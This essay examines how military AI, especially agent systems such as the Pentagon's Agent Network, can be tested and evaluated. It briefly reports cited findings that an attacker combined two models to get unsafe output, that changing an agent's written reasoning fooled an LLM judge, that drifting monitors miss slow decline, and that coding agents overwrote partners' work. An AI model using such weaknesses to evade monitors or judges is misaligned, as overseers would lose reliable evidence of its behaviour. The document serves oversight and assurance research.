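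There is a reasonable case for relying mainly on developers and programme offices for evidence about AI. The developers have the model, its training data and the record of earlier versions. An outside tester who arrives for a few weeks sees only one version, and the programme may replace it before the report is finished. Maven's users and contractors tested successive versions for years, which no visiting team could have done.

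Insiders choose what to test and what to report, which weakens such evidence. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of targets in each of eight kinds of terrain and 40 per cent in each of two others, snow and jungle. Its average over all ten is 80 per cent, but a programme that tested only the first eight could truthfully report 90 per cent. A busy team might have skipped snow only because it had no snowy images. The pressure to leave such gaps grows when officials rank programmes by how fast they deploy.

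How much independence testers need depends on the claim. An outsider can check the logs to verify that a message reaches the launcher within a minute. Testing a claim about how many targets a model finds requires images that the developers have never seen, with labels that someone else has checked. To establish that ordinary soldiers can use the system safely, an outsider would have to choose the soldiers and the scenarios. MORSE Corporation was only partly independent in its work on Maven, because it was separate from the companies whose algorithms it tested but was paid by the programme.

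Early involvement can also weaken the detachment that makes an outsider's judgement valuable. A tester who has helped write a requirement and suggested a repair will eventually be judging partly their own advice. After two years with the team, they may also want the project to succeed. Probasco found that company employees were proud of working with the soldiers and believed in the mission, and government testers working alongside them would probably feel something similar.

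Keeping testers away until near the end is no better, because they may then find that the system does not record the data needed to explain a failure. DOT&E has asked for operational testers to be involved early so that engineers build in the right instruments. CNAS also wants programme offices to talk with testers and operators throughout development, so that what they measure stays relevant to the mission.

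The two aims conflict less if different people pursue them. One group of testers can work with the developers from the start, advising on instruments, data and measures and sharing results as they come in. A second group, which reports to someone outside the programme, can keep its own test data, choose conditions the first group neglected and write the final assessment. It can use the developers' evidence without accepting their conclusions. The second group needs access to the model and to every failed test, and enough people to keep up with new versions.

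## AI agents in command and control: where component evidence stops

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, leads the project, which builds on Palantir's work for Maven. MeriTalk lists operational planning and predictive targeting among its uses. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding but contains no test methods or criteria.

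The department says the agents do not select or strike targets by themselves. But a commander choosing from a list of options can't easily notice one the agents left out.

Other parts of the Pentagon have similar plans. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reported that Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team made up of agents. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and expected that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

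### What an agent adds to a model

An agent is a model inside software that lets it act repeatedly towards a goal, whereas an image detector produces one result for each picture. The software gives the model tools, such as databases and sensors, and a memory that can last across sessions. It may also let one agent, the orchestrator, divide a task among other agents and combine their results.

Suppose an officer asks an agent which ships might threaten a convoy. The agent searches a radar database, has a second agent check satellite images, saves a note and writes a recommendation. Each step's output becomes part of the next step's input. Testers call the whole sequence a trajectory. They have to judge it as well as the final answer, because an agent that consults the wrong database may name the right ship by luck and the wrong one next time.

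### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues asked how much confidence in these systems existing test methods can justify. They screened 26 documents, mainly on US, British and NATO practice, and extracted 240 test practices. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these methods rely on, and sorted them into four groups.

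| Group | What ordinary tests assume | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Combine actions in ways nobody listed |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | Choose its own sources while running |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems stay the same | Gain new tools or agents after approval |
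| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Let an early variation alter every later step |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Change through its memory, with no new version |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Reorder its priorities as events develop |
| Composability | Parts behave together much as they did alone | Act on text from another agent instead of test data |
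| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | Produce recommendations faster than anyone can check them |

The researchers illustrate the assumptions with imagined command scenarios. In one, where specifiability fails, an agent recommends where to send military units. One recommendation moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorted actions by type would class both as "reassign a unit", test one, and assume the result held for the other.

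The same scenario illustrates supervisability. The agent makes new recommendations whenever a unit's status changes, so the officer has the least time for each one when the fighting is heaviest. If the officer approves more and more of them, the agent may have improved or the officer may have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues want testers to record which recommendations operators reject, and why.

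Their main finding is that even accurate results from every required test may not give good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. The weak part of an assurance case for agents would then be the argument from test results to field behaviour, not the results themselves.

### Errors that carry forward

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to complete a task, gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the task is:

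0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

If an agent has a 99 per cent chance of completing each step correctly, and errors are independent, its chance of completing a 100-step task without error is 37 per cent. An agent can therefore score well on single steps and still perform poorly on whole tasks.

An agent that completes 99 per cent of 20-step tasks can fail on only about one step in 2,000. Testers would need nearly 6,000 steps without a failure to show a failure rate that low with 95 per cent confidence. Running 299 complete tasks without a failure would give the same confidence with almost the same number of steps, and would also show how one step affects the next.

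Real agents can do better or worse than this calculation suggests. An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, or the mistake may mislead it at every later step. In a team, an error can also seem more certain as agents pass it on. One agent might report a possible submarine, a second might shorten this to "submarine", and a third might plan around it. Richard and colleagues cite research suggesting that whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. They propose planting known faults at each handover and recording how far each one spreads.

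### Memory that changes the agent

In the researchers' scenario for stability, an agent maintains a shared picture of the area around a naval task group and carries it from one watch to the next. The picture mixes the agent's own inferences with sensor observations, and the incoming officer can't tell them apart. Those inferences didn't exist during testing, but they affect what the agent does next. The software version is the same, so nothing triggers a retest. Testers could freeze the agent's memory to keep it as they tested it, but it couldn't then do its job.

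*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong et al., 2026) measured how much irrelevant memories can alter an agent's actions. For example, a note that the user skims novels might lead an agent to choose a quick check instead of a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue. Across 105 scenarios and eight models, such memories worsened 38 to 83 per cent of the critical settings, depending on the model. Neutral memories changed only 5 to 12 per cent.

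The researchers refined their scenarios to produce as much of this effect as possible, so the rates overstate the usual risk. The experiment is better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it will occur. Military testers could copy its design by running the same task with no memory, with harmless memories, and with memories saved from a real watch. Comparing the results would show how much the earlier evidence still applies.

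### Sound plans that conflict

Engineers joining two ordinary software components can test each one against a written specification of the data the components exchange. AI agents, however, often exchange plain-language summaries, which one agent writes during the task and the other interprets.

In the composability scenario, an orchestrator asks three agents to plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection for a campaign. Each plan is sound by itself, but they assume different positions and timetables. The supply agent might send fuel for a brigade that arrives on day three, while the strike agent has the same brigade attacking on day two. Both plans would pass component tests. Staff officers might have noticed the conflict when they talked to each other, but the orchestrator has replaced that conversation.

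Experiments outside the military have produced similar failures. *CooperBench* (2026) tested pairs of coding agents, with each agent adding one feature to the same software. The pairs succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, around half the rate of a single agent adding both features. Some agents overwrote their partner's changes on the assumption that everything would merge cleanly. The agents used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old models, so the success rate is a poor guide to current ones.

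Models that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which two models each gave unsafe output less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked separately, but an attacker who combined them succeeded 43 per cent of the time. Because the attacker chose that combination, the result is weak evidence about a team of models that engineers designed to work together, but it is good evidence that testers should attack the complete team as well as its members.

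### Testing the whole team

Even tests of the complete team have limits. Six agents that each come in three versions can form 729 teams. Testers can choose 18 of these so that every pair of versions from different agents appears together at least once. Testing only those 18 works well if most faults involve only two agents, but nobody has established that this is true of AI agents.

The same team of agents can also behave very differently between sessions. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports that teams of coding agents with identical settings exchanged an average of 31.4 messages per run in one session and 2.0 in another. Results were similar across sessions when the task dictated how the agents worked together, and differed most when the agents could organise themselves. A commander's planning problem is more like a task that lets agents organise themselves, so a single successful demonstration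 would be weak evidence.

*How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) compared two ways for agents to warn each other about failed attempts. On the first attempt there were no failures to warn about, so the two methods should have performed equally well on the same 100 customer-service tasks. The first method did better by 18 percentage points in one round and worse by 3 in a second. Seven of ten recently published designs for coordinating agents reported gains smaller than the differences chance could produce in this experiment.

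The noise figure comes from one small model on one set of tasks, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call it "local, not universal". Richard and colleagues therefore go too far in treating it as a sign that the seven designs' gains are smaller than the designs' variation between runs. The designs may vary less in their original settings, which nobody has checked. The result still supports repeating every comparison, and it should make officials cautious about a supplier who reports a small improvement from one round of tests.

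### Narrower claims that evidence can support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim that a system of agents is safe and effective. They set out ten narrower claims that evidence might support if the methods mature.

To test the claim that an agent works for a bounded mission, testers need a specific description of that mission. "Supports maritime operations" is too vague, but "suggests which ships a patrol aircraft should inspect, in one sea area, using four named sources" gives them a set of conditions to sample. Developers of automated cars similarly declare the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. The approach is harder to apply in war because an enemy will try to push the agent outside its declared conditions.

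Another claim is that the system enforces certain limits while it runs. An ordinary software checker sits between the model and its tools and compares each proposed action with a written rule. In the scenario with the screening unit, the rule might be that no agent can reassign a unit on a protected list without an officer's approval. Testers could then check that the rule always holds without predicting every plan the agent might make. As with the safety trips on the X-62A, the evidence is about a part of the system that stays the same.

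The checker can enforce only rules that people can write down precisely, which excludes rules such as "Do not endanger the main attack." It also does not protect a unit that an officer forgets to put on the list.

Testers can also measure whether an agent's steps are acceptable, not just its final answer. Reading thousands of trajectories takes people a long time, so some researchers use a second model as a judge. Richard and colleagues consider these judges suitable for exploring results and deciding which ones people should read, but not for certification. They cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

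### Measuring variation between runs

A claim about variation requires testers to run the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a simple measure. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent completes a particular task, its consistency on that task is:

(2*p* − 1)²

Testers then average this over all the tasks. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

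Suppose two agents each complete 80 per cent of their runs. The first always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20, so its consistency is 1. The second has an 80 per cent chance of success on every task, so its consistency is 0.36. An operator can learn not to give the first agent those 20 tasks, but can't avoid the second agent's failures this way because they can occur on any task. Calibrating trust therefore requires both measures, since the two agents have the same success rate and an agent that failed every task would also have a consistency of 1.

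Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose, but reliability, measured by consistency and several other properties, improved only slightly. Testers therefore can't assume that a more accurate new model will also be more predictable.

### Evidence that continues and expires

Some of the evidence about an agent that changes in use has to come from the field. Richard and colleagues list staged fielding among the remedies but do not describe the stages. A service might first run the naval agent alongside officers who work as before. It could then let them use the agent's picture in one sea area, and extend its use later if the results were good.

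During each stage, testers could keep a copy of the agent as approved, with its original memory. They would give the copy a sample of the same live inputs and compare its output with that of the agent in use. A growing difference would show that accumulated memory was having an effect, but someone would still have to investigate whether the effect was good. The agent in use might have learned that a sensor was broken, or it might have stored false information.

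Automatic monitors have a similar weakness. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline, because the baseline shifts with it. Testers can guard against this by also comparing the agent with a fixed baseline recorded before fielding.

If investigators find a false belief, they have to remove it everywhere, because a second agent may have copied "submarine" from the first agent's memory and a third may have based a plan on it. Developers therefore need a record of where each item came from and what depended on it. Richard and colleagues note that developers rarely keep such records, which have to begin when the agent first stores the item.

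Where testers cannot obtain enough evidence, the researchers want a named owner for the remaining uncertainty and defined conditions under which the old evidence expires. Good conditions would include a new tool, a new member of the team, or behaviour outside the range that testers measured. These would be better than a fixed date, which is the simplest condition, because an agent can change a great deal before that date. Officials could agree some changes in advance, as US regulators do for medical devices. For example, they might let developers add a map source without a full retest but require one if developers replace the orchestrator.

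If test results expire, there must also be enough people to retest the systems. If a retest takes ten days and results expire after 30, one team can keep results current for only three systems. The Pentagon's target of making new commercial models available within 30 days could make results expire even sooner. Richard and colleagues do not say how much change should trigger a retest, which they describe as a main unresolved question.

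### How far to rely on the review

The review is good evidence of what public documents on military testing cover, but weaker evidence of what testers do, because classified programmes may have better methods and informal practice may be ahead of the documents. *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (Axios, 2026) reports that security teams continuously scan software for the Army's new command system, NGC2, during integration and throughout its use. Army Cyber Command passes its findings directly to the developers. This is continuous testing, but a code scan would not reveal that an agent had mistaken an inference for an observation.

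Richard and colleagues inferred which test methods should fail from what agents can do, without testing any agents. Many of the remedies they discuss have never been tried in command and control. They also chose their interviewees through personal relationships. The reasoning is plausible, and experiments with coding agents support parts of it, but it can't show how often the failures would occur in a system such as Agent Network. A simple agent with fixed tools, no lasting memory and a short task might break few of the eight assumptions.

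The largest omission is supervisability, which the researchers identify as a problem without assessing how to solve it. They explain that such an assessment would require tests with people, which their collection of methods did not cover, and that operators' reliance can be calibrated only against a known level of performance. The omission matters because the Pentagon's main assurance about Agent Network is that commanders stay in charge of every decision.

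Their second reason is only partly convincing. Testers could begin studying the agent's operators before the agent is finished and stable. They could show officers a mock-up that gives scripted recommendations, some of them wrong, at different speeds. If officers missed most of the errors at the planned speed, the service would know early that the safeguard was weak. Testers would still have to repeat the work with the real agent, whose errors may be harder to recognise.

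### What early tests can still do

Testing agents early is still useful because it can reveal component failures. If the supply agent cannot calculate fuel correctly by itself, adding a strike agent is unlikely to help, and developers can correct the fault before other agents depend on its output. Success in a component test is weaker evidence than it would be for a conventional system, because the agent has not yet worked with the inputs, memories and partners it will have in use.

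Programmes should therefore test agents together early, even if the first versions are crude. A test with three simple agents and an orchestrator could reveal that the planners have not been instructed to use the same timetable, a problem that more tests of the separate agents would not expose. Developers could fix this by making the agents exchange dates and positions in a fixed format, which is much easier before each supplier has built its own.

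Some early work also becomes more important with agents. Testers can't trace where a memory came from if the software never recorded its source, and they can't replay a failure if nobody saved what the tools returned. A programme has to include this record-keeping in its requirements and contracts. It also has to measure the agent's normal variation before fielding, or testers will have no fixed baseline for judging whether the agent has changed.

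A supporter of rapid fielding could argue that if some evidence can come only from use, the service should field the agents sooner. As with Maven, this argument is stronger for supply software than for targeting. Even with supply software, the service would learn little from use unless it had already arranged to record what the agents did.
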